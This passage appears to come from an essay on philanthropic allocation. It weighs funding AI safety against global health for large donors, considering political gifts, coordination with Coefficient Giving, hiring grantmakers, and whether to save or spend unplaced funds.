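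Gifts to politicians might do even more. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI policy, said in reply to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025) that some political donations seemed five times as impactful as the best lobbying groups. This was his impression, and he gave no calculation there. Such gifts are public and legally complicated, and contribution limits may keep the donor from giving the full $1 million this way. An expert giving alone has no colleague to catch mistakes, so the donor could first ask a few people who disagree with the plan to look for problems.

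A foundation giving $1 billion a year will usually want to fund both fields unless it thinks one is much better. It also has to consider how Coefficient Giving would respond. If the foundation took over some of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, Coefficient Giving could fund other AI projects, save the money or spend more on health. If it spent more on health, the foundation's AI money would indirectly fund health programmes such as bed nets. The two funders should discuss their plans before either commits.

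Reich has observed that rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to give everything away in their lifetimes and to avoid hiring a large staff, but he thinks they can usually have only two of the three. At $13 million to $33 million per evaluator, the range found earlier for the two fields, giving away $1 billion a year would take about 30 to 77 evaluators. The foundation can avoid hiring them by delegating. In health, it can give through GiveWell, as Coefficient Giving does. In AI safety, the obvious adviser is Coefficient Giving, but relying on it would make the field depend even more on one organization's judgment.

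Suppose the foundation prefers to choose its own AI grants and starts with five grantmakers who can each place $30 million well. They can grant $150 million in the first year, which leaves $850 million. The argument for moving money to health because AI safety lacks people is strongest in this case, but the foundation still has to compare giving the $850 million to health with saving it.

Suppose the foundation believes that a well-placed dollar for AI safety does three times as much good as a dollar for global health. If other donors' AI safety spending quadruples and there is a 10% chance each year of being too late, a dollar saved for four years keeps about 43% of its value. It then does 1.3 times as much good as a dollar given to health today, so saving is slightly better. If the yearly chance is 25%, the saved dollar does only 0.6 times as much good, and the foundation should give the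 $850 million to health now. A foundation that expects AI to advance very quickly therefore has a stronger reason to give health the money it can't yet place in AI safety, and to hire more grantmakers now so that it has less left over next year.
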